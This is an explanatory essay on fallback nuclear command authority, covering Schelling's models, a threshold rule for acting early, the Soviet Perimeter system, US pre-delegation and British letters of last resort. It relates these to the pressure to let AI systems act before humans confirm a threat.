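# Fallback authority that survives an attack or failure, and the pressure to let AI systems act first

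## Why someone who can still act later need not act early

A fallback authority is a person or body that can still make decisions, and have others carry them out, after the normal chain of command or control has failed. Nuclear planners worked on the idea first, because a surprise attack might kill a country's leaders or cut them off from their weapons. The same kind of question now arises in cyber defence and in running AI systems. People sometimes hand a decision to a fast or automatic system because they fear losing the power to decide later. A fallback that survives the attack or failure should weaken that motive. If a leader or their successor will still be able to act in an hour, the leader can use that hour to check whether the alarm is true.

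Leaders may have far less than an hour to respond. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, once took a call from the Pentagon's command centre about a missile apparently launched by a submarine off the coast of Oregon. The call, which was a false alarm, made Odom "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*. On 9 November 1979, a test scenario mistakenly entered the live computer system of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, and its screens showed 1,400 Soviet ballistic missiles heading for North America. Eight minutes later, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way, according to records at the National Security Archive. Unredacted (2012), a blog on declassified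 records, retells a story about that night in which Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, put the president's time to order retaliation at three to seven minutes. The story's details are now in doubt.

### Terms

Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons on sensor reports of an attack, before any warhead has landed. American documents often use the term "launch under attack", and the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two identically during the Cold War, according to a collection of declassified papers from the National Security Archive (2019). People still argue over the labels. War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, a defence of the American arrangement, quotes a State Department fact sheet stating that the country has no launch-on-warning doctrine. Christopher Ford, a former American non-proliferation official, cleared up much of this in *Playing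 for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (2010) by separating having the option from having the policy. He wrote that the United States and Russia both keep missiles that could leave their silos before an incoming attack landed, but that neither country's doctrine commits it to using them that way.

A country that means to wait needs a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Its weapons and the means of commanding them must be survivable, meaning that they still work after the attack. One way to preserve command is pre-delegation, which gives subordinates advance permission to act if they cannot reach their superiors. Another is a system like Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built to get a launch order out even if the leadership had died.

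An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Preemptive autonomy is permission for a system to act on a threat before a human has confirmed it, because waiting seems too risky. Routine delegation is letting a system do ordinary work without approving each step, for convenience rather than from fear of delay. A checkpoint is a saved state of a system, and rollback returns the system to that state. When an effect can't be erased, compensation may offset it, as a refund offsets a wrong charge. An escalation channel lets an agent refer a conflict to a human for review.

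### The burglar downstairs

The economist Thomas Schelling first set out the problem of haste at the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute, in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). The chapter of the same name in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published 1960) opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may think the burglar thinks so, so either may fire in what looks like self-defence.

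Schelling tried to model how such fears might feed on each other and found, at first, that between calculating players they do not. In his model, each side gets 1 for peace, 0 if both attack, *h* for a successful surprise attack and −*h* for suffering one. Each side also has some known probability of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or a mistake. Holding back remains the better choice as long as the other side's probability of such an attack stays below 1 − *h*.

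In Schelling's example *h* is 0.5, so the limit is also 0.5. If each side has a 0.2 chance of attacking wrongly, restraint is worth 0.64 to each and a surprise attack only 0.4, so neither chooses to attack. If one side's chance rises to 0.8, its opponent does better by attacking (0.1) than by holding back (−0.14). The unreliable side can foresee that, so it attacks too. Layers of "he thinks I think" reasoning don't add to the danger, so neither side chooses to attack unless the basic danger is large enough to make one of them do so.

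The spiral returns when Schelling adds an imperfect warning system, whose operators can mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking aircraft. For a given amount of money and ingenuity, requiring less evidence before responding makes missed attacks less likely but false alarms more likely. A government that grows more afraid of attack will rationally require less evidence. That raises the chance that it attacks by mistake, which gives its rival more to fear and a reason to require less evidence too. Schelling called this "the rational, mechanical counterpart of our nervousness in facing the burglar". Both sides end up worse off than necessary. In the symmetrical version, if a surprise victory is worth less than peace, both would be better off agreeing to have no warning system.

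When a response is automated, people decide beforehand how much evidence will trigger it, and fear pushes them to set that threshold low. Schelling made a related argument in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), that accidents do not cause wars by themselves. Somebody has to decide on war, so part of the remedy lies in the conditions under which people decide.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling argued that two countries whose retaliatory forces could survive an attack would have no strong temptation to strike first, and "less need to react quickly" to what might be a false alarm. Similarly, if two gunfighters could each be sure of living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain by drawing first. By this reasoning, 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a ten per cent chance of surviving. Schelling was writing about weapons, but a hidden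 submarine is of little use to a president who cannot contact it. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study for Congress by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, identifies the risk of losing contact with the force as a possible source of pressure to launch. It therefore recommends making communications and command survivable along with the weapons.

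### A rule for acting early

Schelling writes in a footnote that holding back makes sense while the odds of an attack are smaller than the harm from wrongly attacking divided by the harm from wrongly failing to attack. With one more term for the fallback, the same comparison applies to any kind of alarm.

Say that the alarm is real with probability *p*. Acting on a false alarm costs *C*. Waiting on a real one costs *L* if the person in charge loses authority and nothing replaces it. A fallback survives with probability *s*. Assume for now that acting early on a real alarm avoids the loss entirely. Acting early then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, since it hurts only if the alarm is false. Waiting has an expected cost of *p*(1 − *s*)*L*, since it hurts only if the alarm is real and the fallback fails too. Acting early is the cheaper choice only if

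*p* > *C* / (*C* + (1 − *s*)*L*)

Suppose *C* = 20 and *L* = 100. Only their ratio affects the threshold. With no fallback, the threshold is 20/120, or 0.17, so a leader who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the missiles are real should fire. If the fallback has a 0.9 chance of surviving, the threshold rises to 0.67. If that chance is 0.99, the threshold is 0.95, and the leader should wait unless nearly certain that the missiles are real.

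A fallback with an even chance of surviving raises the threshold only from 0.17 to 0.29, and most of the increase comes as survival nears certainty. The larger the potential loss, the more reliable the fallback must be for a leader to wait. With *L* at 1,000, even a fallback that survives 99 times in 100 gives a threshold of only 0.67. However, a mistaken nuclear launch would very likely start the war it was meant to respond to, so *C* may be closer to *L* than in these examples. If both are 100, the threshold is 0.5 even with no fallback.

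### Losing authority and losing time

So far waiting has been dangerous for one reason, that nobody may be left to decide. Often the wait does harm of its own. An intruder copies files while the security team deliberates, and the files are gone even if the whole team is still at its desks. Call this damage *D*, and assume that acting early would have prevented it. The threshold becomes

*C* / (*C* + (1 − *s*)*L* + *D*)

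| Chance that the fallback survives (*s*) | Threshold with *D* = 0 | Threshold with *D* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

With *D* at 30, a perfect fallback raises the threshold to at most 0.40. It removes the fear of losing control but does not reduce the harm from delay. Someone facing an alarm with a 50% chance of being real should therefore still act at once, even with a flawless chain of succession.

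Nuclear strategy involves both kinds of pressure. Chambers and colleagues list three circumstances in which the United States might gain from using nuclear weapons promptly. One is the need to launch before an attack destroys the weapons or disables command, which is the fear a fallback addresses. The others are restoring deterrence after an enemy has already used nuclear weapons, and hitting enemy nuclear forces before they fire. In those two cases, the US position may get worse even if the president is safe. Consistent with this, the study recommends more survivable forces and command but rejects giving up the prompt option. Ford similarly proposes leaving launch-ready missiles as they are while using missile defence and sturdier command systems to reduce the incentive to fire them.

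In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes how quickly the military began to plan a response. Officials called off the interception after finding that an AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo for an analyst, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026), which relays CNN's account from four anonymous sources. The near miss had little to do with losing authority, since no chain of command was in danger. The pressure to act came from an estimate of *p* that was far too high, and perhaps from some worry that the ship would get away. A stronger fallback would have made no difference,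 and the interception was avoided because officials checked the report.

### What the fallback has to be

It is easy to overstate the rule's *s*, the chance that the fallback survives given that the alarm is real. A fallback counts only if it is independent of whatever failed. A deputy in the same building, or a backup that the same password unlocks, may hold up in every ordinary outage but do badly in a deliberate attack. Chambers and colleagues regard an attack aimed at the national leadership as the most worrying for decision time. If a fallback survives 99 in 100 accidents but only half of such attacks, the leader's threshold with the original numbers is 0.29 rather than 0.95.

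Fallback authority also has to be available in time. A successor who needs a day to take over does not protect against harm that grows by the hour, and the loss moves from *L* to *D*. Estimates of how much time is enough vary considerably. Robert McNamara, as defense secretary, told a senator in 1961 that fifteen minutes of warning would allow officials to assess the evidence, convene the president and commanders, and launch bombers and some missiles. Whether anyone could do this well remained unsettled after twenty years of later argument, much of it in the National Security Archive collection.

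People must also recognise the fallback as legitimate. If a surviving official's right to command is open to dispute, officers may refuse the order, or different officers may obey different people. Legitimacy therefore affects *s* as well as being a constitutional matter, which is why the order of succession should be fixed before the crisis.

The person deciding also has to believe the fallback will survive, because a leader acts on an estimate of *s*, whatever its true value. If the fallback would survive 99 times in 100 but the president thinks its chances are even, the president fires at 0.29. Early planners showed signs of this doubt. General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, wanted a missile force that could survive an attack and also react two to five minutes after warning. Gerard Smith, who ran policy planning at the State Department, pointed out that missiles that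 would survive did not need to react so fast. McNamara, by contrast with Norstad, told an Air Force general that the country would never launch on warning while he was in office, even if that took 10,000 Minuteman missiles, by one witness's account. A leader can also make the opposite mistake, trusting a fallback that won't survive and waiting when waiting is ruinous.

### Where the rule is too simple

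For nuclear weapons, the most doubtful assumption is that acting early prevents the loss of authority, because launching does not stop warheads already in flight. In 1979 Odom argued against the launch-under-attack option partly because the missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos". If early action prevents only half of the loss, the no-fallback threshold rises from 0.17 to 0.29. If it prevents none, fear of losing authority is no reason to act early.

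The rule also treats *p* as a known number, but governments often skip the estimate. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* criticizes the Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy, for assuming the danger of a surprise attack and never weighing it against the added risk of a mistaken launch. In Schelling's warning-system model, *p* also depends partly on how frightened the other side is, so a fallback that calms a rival may reduce the number of real attacks as well as raise the threshold for answering them. AI could raise or lower *p*, or a leader's estimate of it. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, thinks AI could improve how early-warning systems process and verify information. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, expect current AI systems to speed up escalation and overload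 decision-makers with information.

Another assumption is that waiting settles the question. A nuclear detonation would settle it, but a suspected intrusion into a computer network may look just as ambiguous an hour later, in which case the delay has incurred *D* and resolved very little.

*C* depends on whether anyone can take the action back. Around 1960, analysts at the National Security Council doubted that the United States should ever launch ballistic missiles on a warning system's evidence alone, because commanders could recall bombers after a false alarm but nobody could recall a missile. Ronald Reagan's 1981 directive on nuclear policy kept the distinction. It called for the United States not to rely on irrevocable launches, but to be ready to send up the recallable bombers on warning. Being able to recall a mistake lowers *C*, which makes early action *more* attractive. If *C* falls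 from 20 to 5, with a fallback at 0.9 and no harm from delay, the threshold drops from 0.67 to 0.33. Rollback can therefore favour either waiting or acting early. If it lets people regain control after a failure, it raises *s* and favours waiting. If it easily reverses a mistaken action, it favours letting the system act first, and it may also make people readier to hand over ordinary work where no alarm is involved.

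## The Soviet Perimeter system

In 1985 the Soviet Union had 1,398 launchers for intercontinental missiles, with at least 6,420 warheads, according to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, which relies heavily on the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009). Despite this arsenal, Soviet leaders were not sure that anyone would survive an attack to order a launch. A missile fired from the United States took about half an hour to arrive, but one fired from a submarine near the Soviet coast might take only a few minutes. Early submarine missiles were too inaccurate to hit much besides cities, but the Trident missiles that the US Navy deployed from 1979 could also threaten military targets.

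In December 1983, the United States put Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Soviet planners assumed they would have 10 to 15 minutes between the first radar signal and impact, according to Thompson's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), an article in *Wired*. Beudot puts the flight time to Moscow at six minutes. Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on strategic arms, concluded that the Pershings must be aimed at the leadership in Moscow, because they could not reach most Soviet missiles. His remarks appear in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull's *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), a study for the Pentagon based on interviews with Soviet and American officials.

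These weapons increased an existing fear of "decapitation", a strike that kills the leadership. An interview about Hoffman's book in Daily Kos (2009) dates that fear to the late 1970s, but work on Perimeter began in 1974. The older problem was communications. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995), a doctoral thesis that uses the same interviews, reports that a single military cable linked Moscow with the Far East. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had chaired the rocket forces' committee on science and technology, calculated that after a full-scale attack the country could launch only 2 per cent of its missiles. The rocket forces' research institute estimated 10 per cent.

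Andrian Danilevich, a general who shaped much of the General Staff's nuclear strategy, told Hines and colleagues that planners considered a tenth of the original arsenal enough to do unacceptable damage. Soviet retaliation would have been barely adequate by the institute's estimate and too small by a factor of five by Kalashnikov's.

### From alarm to launch

Thompson describes Perimeter's operation as follows:

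1. In a crisis, a senior official switches the system on. At other times it is largely dormant.
2. Sensors monitor Soviet territory for the ground shock, radiation and air pressure of a nuclear explosion.
3. If the readings indicate a nuclear strike, the system checks for a working line to the General Staff's war room. If the line works, and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour pass without further signs of attack, the system shuts down. Its designers assumed that in this case living commanders could give the order themselves.
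4. If the line is dead, authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, whatever their rank.
5. If the people in the bunker decide to fire, command rockets take off and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

In Hoffman's account, as Beudot summarises it, three duty officers sit in a spherical bunker deep underground. They can fire only if the leadership has given permission in advance, contact with it has failed, and the sensors indicate an attack. According to Kataev, each command rocket served a particular cluster of missiles. The rockets' silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, compared with over 100 for ordinary missile silos. Engineers flew the rocket seven times between 1979 and 1986, and six of the flights were fully successful. The system entered service in January 1985.

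Perimeter sent launch orders straight to the missiles, which took their ordinary crews out of the decision. During exercises, many officers who received a launch order had called headquarters to check it. Beudot counts these calls as a flaw that Perimeter fixed, but they were also a safeguard. With Perimeter, only the people in the bunker could still hesitate.

Perimeter combined pre-delegation with a way of sending the launch order that could survive an attack. It could act only after a weapon had exploded, so it was not preemptive autonomy. But Soviet leaders wanted to be surer that someone could still respond afterward, and they automated much of that response.

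Kataev described a second use for the rockets, in which the leadership itself would send them up because an attack was too close for normal launch procedures. This would help the country launch under attack and make a hasty decision easier to carry out.

### A system to calm its owners

Thompson's main source was Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who helped build Perimeter. Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former space official, both said that its purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who knew revenge was certain would have less reason to fire on a doubtful radar signal. The leader could switch Perimeter on and wait instead. If the signal turned out to be a flock of geese, the system would stand down. If the attack was real, it would cause explosions on Soviet soil, which are far easier to confirm than distant launches. Zheleznyakov said the point was "to cool down all these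 hotheads and extremists". Under the previous section's rule, this means Perimeter was meant to raise *s*.

Hoffman's account is a little different. In it, a leader who does not know whether missiles are coming, and would rather not be the one to decide, presses a button that passes the decision to the officers in the bunker. Soviet leaders may well have wanted to be relieved of that decision. Danilevich recalled that at an exercise in 1972, Leonid Brezhnev turned pale and sweated when he had to press a practice launch button, and repeatedly asked his defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise. Yarynich's remarks also partly support Hoffman. He told Thompson, with approval, that Perimeter takes "unique responsibility" away from politicians and the military.

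In both accounts the leader waits, but they differ on what happens if the leader survives. In Yarynich's version, the leader has gained time and must still use it well. In the other, a leader who pressed the button to avoid the decision would face it again as soon as the first bomb fell somewhere other than Moscow, because the bunker crew has no authority while the line to the General Staff works.

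The system still carries some risk of a mistaken launch, which now depends on the sensors, the communication lines and the crew. When an interviewer asked whether an earthquake could trigger it, Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, replied that it was off except in a crisis. That is only partly reassuring, because Yarynich expected leaders to switch it on when a crisis produced a false alarm.

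Yarynich answered the same worry by stressing that the crew *can* launch, and so can also refuse. But when Thompson asked him what he would do alone in the bunker, Yarynich could not say. Hoffman thought well-drilled officers would follow their short checklist and fire. Yarynich hoped they might see no point in firing if half the globe was already gone.

### How automatic was it?

The witnesses disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever deployed a version of Perimeter that needed no crew. Many of them called this automatic version the "Dead Hand", a name others use for the whole system.

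| Witness | Position | Account of the automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin, 1992 | Deputy chief of staff, rocket forces | In place; once it is on, nobody needs to push a button |
| Danilevich, 1992 | General Staff strategist | Considered, then rejected as too dangerous |
| Kataev, 1993 | Central Committee adviser | In place; leaders release it and sensors do the rest |
| Viktor Surikov, 1993 | Deputy director of a missile research institute | Designed under him, then rejected |
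| Yarynich, 2009 | Colonel who helped build Perimeter | High command rejected several automatic designs; Perimeter needs a human |

Surikov and Korobushin contradict each other most directly. Surikov told Hines and colleagues that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev rejected the design on the advice of a trusted general. That general was Korobushin, who had told Hines months earlier, with some anger, that the system existed.

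Kataev's testimony is weaker evidence for the automatic trigger than it first appears. People often quote him as saying that the Dead Hand was "definitely operational" by the early 1980s, but he was answering a question about the command missiles. He also said those missiles were in service by the mid to late 1970s, when test flights had barely started. Danilevich said that the idea of an automatic trigger came to nothing, but shortly before that he had described a missile that would signal the remaining weapons to fire after seismic readings showed a massive hit.

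Another general, Iurii Kirshin, thought Danilevich knew more about strategy than Korobushin did, because rocket officers knew their equipment but not the most sensitive plans. Korobushin, as a rocket officer, might still be the better source on whether a piece of equipment existed. Hines concluded that the Soviet Union very probably deployed the command missiles. He thought the automatic trigger probably reached the design stage and possibly prototype tests, but he was unsure whether it was ever fully deployed.

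Yarynich's version reconciles most of these accounts. If the high command rejected the fully automatic designs and accepted one with officers in a bunker, Danilevich and Surikov could be right about the automatic designs and Kataev partly right about the one that was accepted. Korobushin's remark about the button still doesn't fit, unless he meant that no one in the leadership had to push it. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who wrote about the system for years, also came to describe it as less automatic. In 1993 he described a system that could fire many missiles automatically, but by 2007 he was calling it "semi-automatic".

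### Did anyone wait because of it?

Perimeter could have restrained Soviet leaders only if they trusted it enough to wait out an alarm, whether it was fully automated or relied on a dependable crew. Neither Thompson nor the officers Hines interviewed describe a case of anyone switching Perimeter on after an ambiguous warning, or putting off a launch because it existed. Thompson credits the system with restraining Moscow during "the hottest days of the Cold War", but dates its arrival to 1985, after some of the most dangerous years. It was not yet in service during the best-known Soviet false alarm, in September 1983, when satellites reported American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false.

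The testimony also came late. Thompson interviewed his witnesses about 24 years after the system entered service, and Hines interviewed his seven or eight years after, though nearly two decades after design work began. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, note that time and selective memory distort such interviews. People who helped build a doomsday device also have an obvious reason to remember it as a safety measure.

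The earlier interviews mostly suggest the opposite. Danilevich himself brought up false warnings from geese, but he described the remedy as a new procedure that involved several people in the decision, followed later by a briefcase with launch codes. He did not mention Perimeter in that connection. He also thought that better early warning and faster missiles had made automatic retaliation unnecessary, because there was now time to assemble "a whole quorum of decision makers". Involving more people may well make a mistake less likely, but they would be deciding while the warheads were still in the air. The improvement therefore makes launch on warning more workable but does not help a country wait for the first explosion.

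Korobushin said bluntly that his main objective had been a control system that could launch as soon as it detected an American launch. By his timings, satellites would report an attack about 30 minutes before impact, and radar would confirm it about 14 minutes before. The leadership might then take ten minutes to decide, the order would reach every launch site in 13 seconds, and the missiles would need 60 seconds to get ready. That would leave just under three minutes before impact. A Pershing with a six-minute flight would land before a ten-minute decision was made, and in that case a fallback like Perimeter would have had a real use.

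Surikov went further, saying the basic Soviet posture was to strike first once an attack seemed certain, because well-informed leaders did not believe their systems could survive an attack and retaliate. According to Hines, commanders who had fought in the Second World War associated waiting with the German surprise attack of 1941. Perimeter was of little help to such people because it could not protect anything that an American strike would destroy, only retaliate afterward. A commander who hoped to hit American missiles before they left their silos would still have had reason to launch quickly.

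Some evidence supports Yarynich. Brezhnev renounced preemption around 1980, and Hines found that the political leadership had adopted a posture of retaliation by the mid-1980s. Hines lists the Dead Hand among the measures that prepared for this posture. A system that guarantees retaliation suits a government that intends to wait. But the decision to wait may have come first, and Perimeter may have been one of its results.

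The surviving arguments for guaranteed retaliation are also mostly about the Americans. At a Defence Council meeting in 1969, Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Academy of Sciences, urged the leadership to make sure the country could strike back. One participant recalled him arguing that nothing else would deter the United States from striking first. He does not seem to have argued that this ability would calm Soviet leaders.

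It is also unclear how well the leaders knew Perimeter. Danilevich recalled that after the 1972 exercise the political leadership did not take part in any nuclear exercise until at least 1990. Leaders who had never practised with Perimeter would have had only minutes to decide whether to trust it with the country's survival. Yarynich may well be right about what its builders intended, but nothing in the testimony shows that the system changed a decision.

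### Why keep it secret?

Moscow did not tell Washington about Perimeter. George Shultz, secretary of state for most of Ronald Reagan's presidency, told Thompson that he had never heard of it. Neither had Yuli Kvitsinsky, the lead Soviet arms negotiator at the time.

Keeping Perimeter secret did not defeat its purpose of reassuring Soviet leaders, because only the few who might otherwise launch too soon had to believe in it. Secrecy may even have strengthened their confidence, since an enemy would find it hard to disable a system it did not know about.

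Thompson takes the silence as a sign that Perimeter was never an ordinary deterrent. This is weak evidence, because a military that kept information from its own negotiators might have hidden almost anything. Guy Raz, who interviewed Thompson on KPBS radio, found the theory odd because the United States had publicised its missile defence plans as a deterrent, and he would have expected the Soviets to do the same with Perimeter. Thompson replied that the Soviets thought very differently about deterrence, and said he thought the system had made the world safer overall.

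Perimeter would have made Soviet retaliation more believable, but because Moscow kept it secret, it had almost no deterrent value. An American planner who believed that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation had no reason to reconsider, so the decapitating strike Moscow feared looked more promising than it was. Meanwhile, Soviet officials were loudly promising an all-out response to even a single American nuclear weapon. Danilevich called those statements propaganda and said that the leaders would have met to discuss what to do.

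By 2009 Yarynich wanted the system made public, arguing that silence about it increased the risk in future crises. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) acknowledged the safeguards but warned that such a system could turn a single accident into a nuclear holocaust.

### Perimeter today

Russia kept the system after the Soviet Union collapsed. Thompson reported in 2009 that Russia was still upgrading it. He told ABC News that it was on lower alert than before (*Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, 2009). Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, described it to Thompson as "just another cog in the machine". In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergey Karakayev, confirmed that it was operational.

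In 2018, Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said that Perimeter might become ineffective after the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the 1987 agreement that had eliminated the Pershing II. Without the treaty, missiles with similarly short flight times could return to Europe. If Yesin is right, Russia would again have reason to doubt that its fallback would survive an attack and to rely more on launching early.

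Yarynich suggested in 2009 that publicity might let Perimeter deter future enemies. In 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to the Dead Hand in a social media post during a public quarrel with Donald Trump. Trump responded with a counter-threat, announcing on 1 August that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions.

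## American and British arrangements for keeping nuclear authority alive

The United States took up the problem nearly twenty years before Soviet engineers began work on Perimeter, and its arrangements relied more on people than the Soviet system did. In March 1956 President Dwight Eisenhower asked the State and Defense Departments to draft a policy on using nuclear weapons without a new order from the president. Later that year he approved instructions that let air defence forces fire them at bombers attacking American territory. By late 1959 he had extended this advance authority, known as pre-delegation, to the heads of Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and missiles, and of the American commands in Europe and the Atlantic. The chronology comes from the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release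 Authority* (1998).

The instructions themselves stayed secret until Burr (2001) published most of the text in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*. They covered a nuclear attack on the United States, missiles launched at it from a submarine, and a major assault on large American forces abroad. A commander could act if the president was out of reach, but also if "the urgency of time and circumstances" left no chance to ask. The first condition made the commander a fallback authority, while the second gave him something closer to preemptive autonomy, since he could fire without consulting a president who might still be alive.

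The instructions also did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on American forces overseas. If Soviet-bloc armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons alone, the European commander could have used his pre-delegated authority to fire nuclear weapons first, which could have started a nuclear war.

Eisenhower knew that delegating nuclear authority was risky, and he tightened the drafts himself. At a meeting in June 1958 he objected that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". Only six or seven top commanders were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that nobody else had seen them. The permission ended as soon as a commander could reach the president or a successor.

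The conditions for retaliating after an attack on the United States were stricter. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* required that a nuclear attack had "in fact occurred", that the commander had authenticated it by procedures the president had approved, and that nobody could reach the Joint Chiefs. Their *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* added that bomber crews should know they might be recalled before reaching their targets.

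### The case against giving subordinates early authority

In January 1961, McGeorge Bundy, John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, warned him that under these instructions a subordinate who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in place, so they were in force during the Berlin and Cuban crises.

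Robert McNamara worried more about honest mistakes. In January 1963 he told other officials that a commander might confuse an accidental launch or explosion with an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide how to respond. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that Lyndon Johnson approve updated instructions that were "basically the same" as Eisenhower's. Burr repeats the political scientist Peter Roman's question of why civilian leaders so willingly gave up some of their control. Perhaps they had no other way to fill the gap that cancelling the instructions would have left.

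Arceneaux (2023) generalizes the objection in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*. Every nuclear state wants weapons that always fire when ordered and never fire otherwise, but measures that help with one aim tend to hurt the other. Every state must hand over the ability to fire at some point, since somebody has to launch the weapons, so Arceneaux classifies states by when they hand it over.

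| Lower commanders can fire from | Name | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | Delegative control | Accidents, or a commander firing to avoid being overrun |
| Early in a crisis | Conditional control | The enemy mistakes preparations for an attack, and politicians lose oversight as confusion grows |
| Late in a crisis | Assertive control | A first strike may prevent any response |

Arceneaux places Russia and North Korea in the middle row and China in the last, and considers assertive control the safest for everyone in a crisis. The main reply to the objection is that the state that adopts assertive control bears its disadvantages. A government that keeps all authority at the centre gives its enemy a reason to attack the centre and its own leaders a reason to fire before they lose the chance.

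Eisenhower responded by attaching conditions. A commander who may act only after an authenticated attack, and only while cut off from Washington, has no authority to act in normal circumstances. This guards fairly well against a reckless general, but it answers McNamara's objection less well, because a commander who has lost contact with Washington has also lost the best way to check what happened.

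In *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, Davis (2019), a former senior Pentagon official, proposes a compromise that would ban pre-delegation except as an option during a high alert. That comes close to conditional control, with the dangers Arceneaux describes. A variant in one of Davis's footnotes looks better, because it would give the authority only to commanders of missile submarines, and only in periods of major tension with a comparable power. A hidden submarine is not at risk of being overrun by an enemy army, so its captain has little reason to hurry.

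### The British letters

Britain relies on its submarine captains all the time. Its small territory and concentrated population make it especially vulnerable to nuclear attack, and a few warheads might leave nobody in London with the authority to give an order. Each new prime minister therefore handwrites four identical letters, one for the commander of each ballistic missile submarine, after the Chief of the Defence Staff has explained what damage a Trident missile can do. These "letters of last resort" set out what the commander should do if a nuclear strike has destroyed the British government. They stay sealed on board, and officials destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves office, so only the writer knows their contents.

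This arrangement can preserve the prime minister's decision even if the prime minister is killed. Nobody has to find a successor or brief a frightened politician in the minutes before impact. A prime minister who trusts the letter and the submarine does not need to retaliate on a radar signal, whether the letter orders retaliation or forbids it.

But the prime minister writes the letter without knowing who will attack, why, or what will be left of either country. The captain must then work out from under the sea whether the government has gone or the radio has merely failed. This is McNamara's problem again, although the captain of a hidden submarine can take longer over it than a general whose bombers are on a runway.

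Under Eisenhower's instructions, commanders had to judge whether the circumstances justified using nuclear weapons. A British captain has to establish that the government is gone, but can then follow the prime minister's decision, unless the letter leaves the choice to the captain.

### Why the United States kept launch under attack

American submarines could also have retaliated after an attack, but the United States still kept the option to launch under attack. Davis, who analysed nuclear policy for the Pentagon during the Cold War, explains why. In the mid-1980s, the most credible assessment was that the command system would ensure devastating retaliation even after a Soviet first strike. But people worried that in an extreme crisis the military would tell the president to launch under attack, because nobody could rule out the command system being paralysed. Even if it held up, retaliating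 after the strike would be much less effective.

Advisers might even urge the president to strike before the Soviets did. The side that struck first would probably have more weapons left afterwards and might be able to force the other to surrender. Davis imagines an adviser admitting in a hallway that no one knew what would happen, but arguing that a first strike offered the only chance of "meaningful national survival".

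This is the best evidence that surviving weapons are not enough if authority may not survive, but Davis is describing a worry and an imagined conversation, not advice that a president is known to have received. Also, only the fear of paralysis is about authority. The vulnerable silos and the advantage of going first belong under *D*, the harm from delay, which no chain of succession reduces.

James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, thinks it would be "very difficult" to get a usable decision from a successor if the president died before acting. Partly to deal with this problem, the United States had modified four Boeing 747s as flying command posts by the mid-1970s, with a conference room for nine people, so that a president could run a nuclear war from the air. During the false alarm of November 1979, one of them took off from Andrews Air Force Base without the president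 or the defense secretary, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). In a real attack, the plane would have survived without the people who had the authority to use it on board.

Such aircraft also depend on warning. In their report to the Armed Services Committee, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater (1980) pointed out that missiles from submarines could quickly destroy many of the ground radars and command posts. The country would then depend on whatever aircraft had taken off in time. The fallback therefore also needed a fast response, although an aircraft can land again if the alarm is false.

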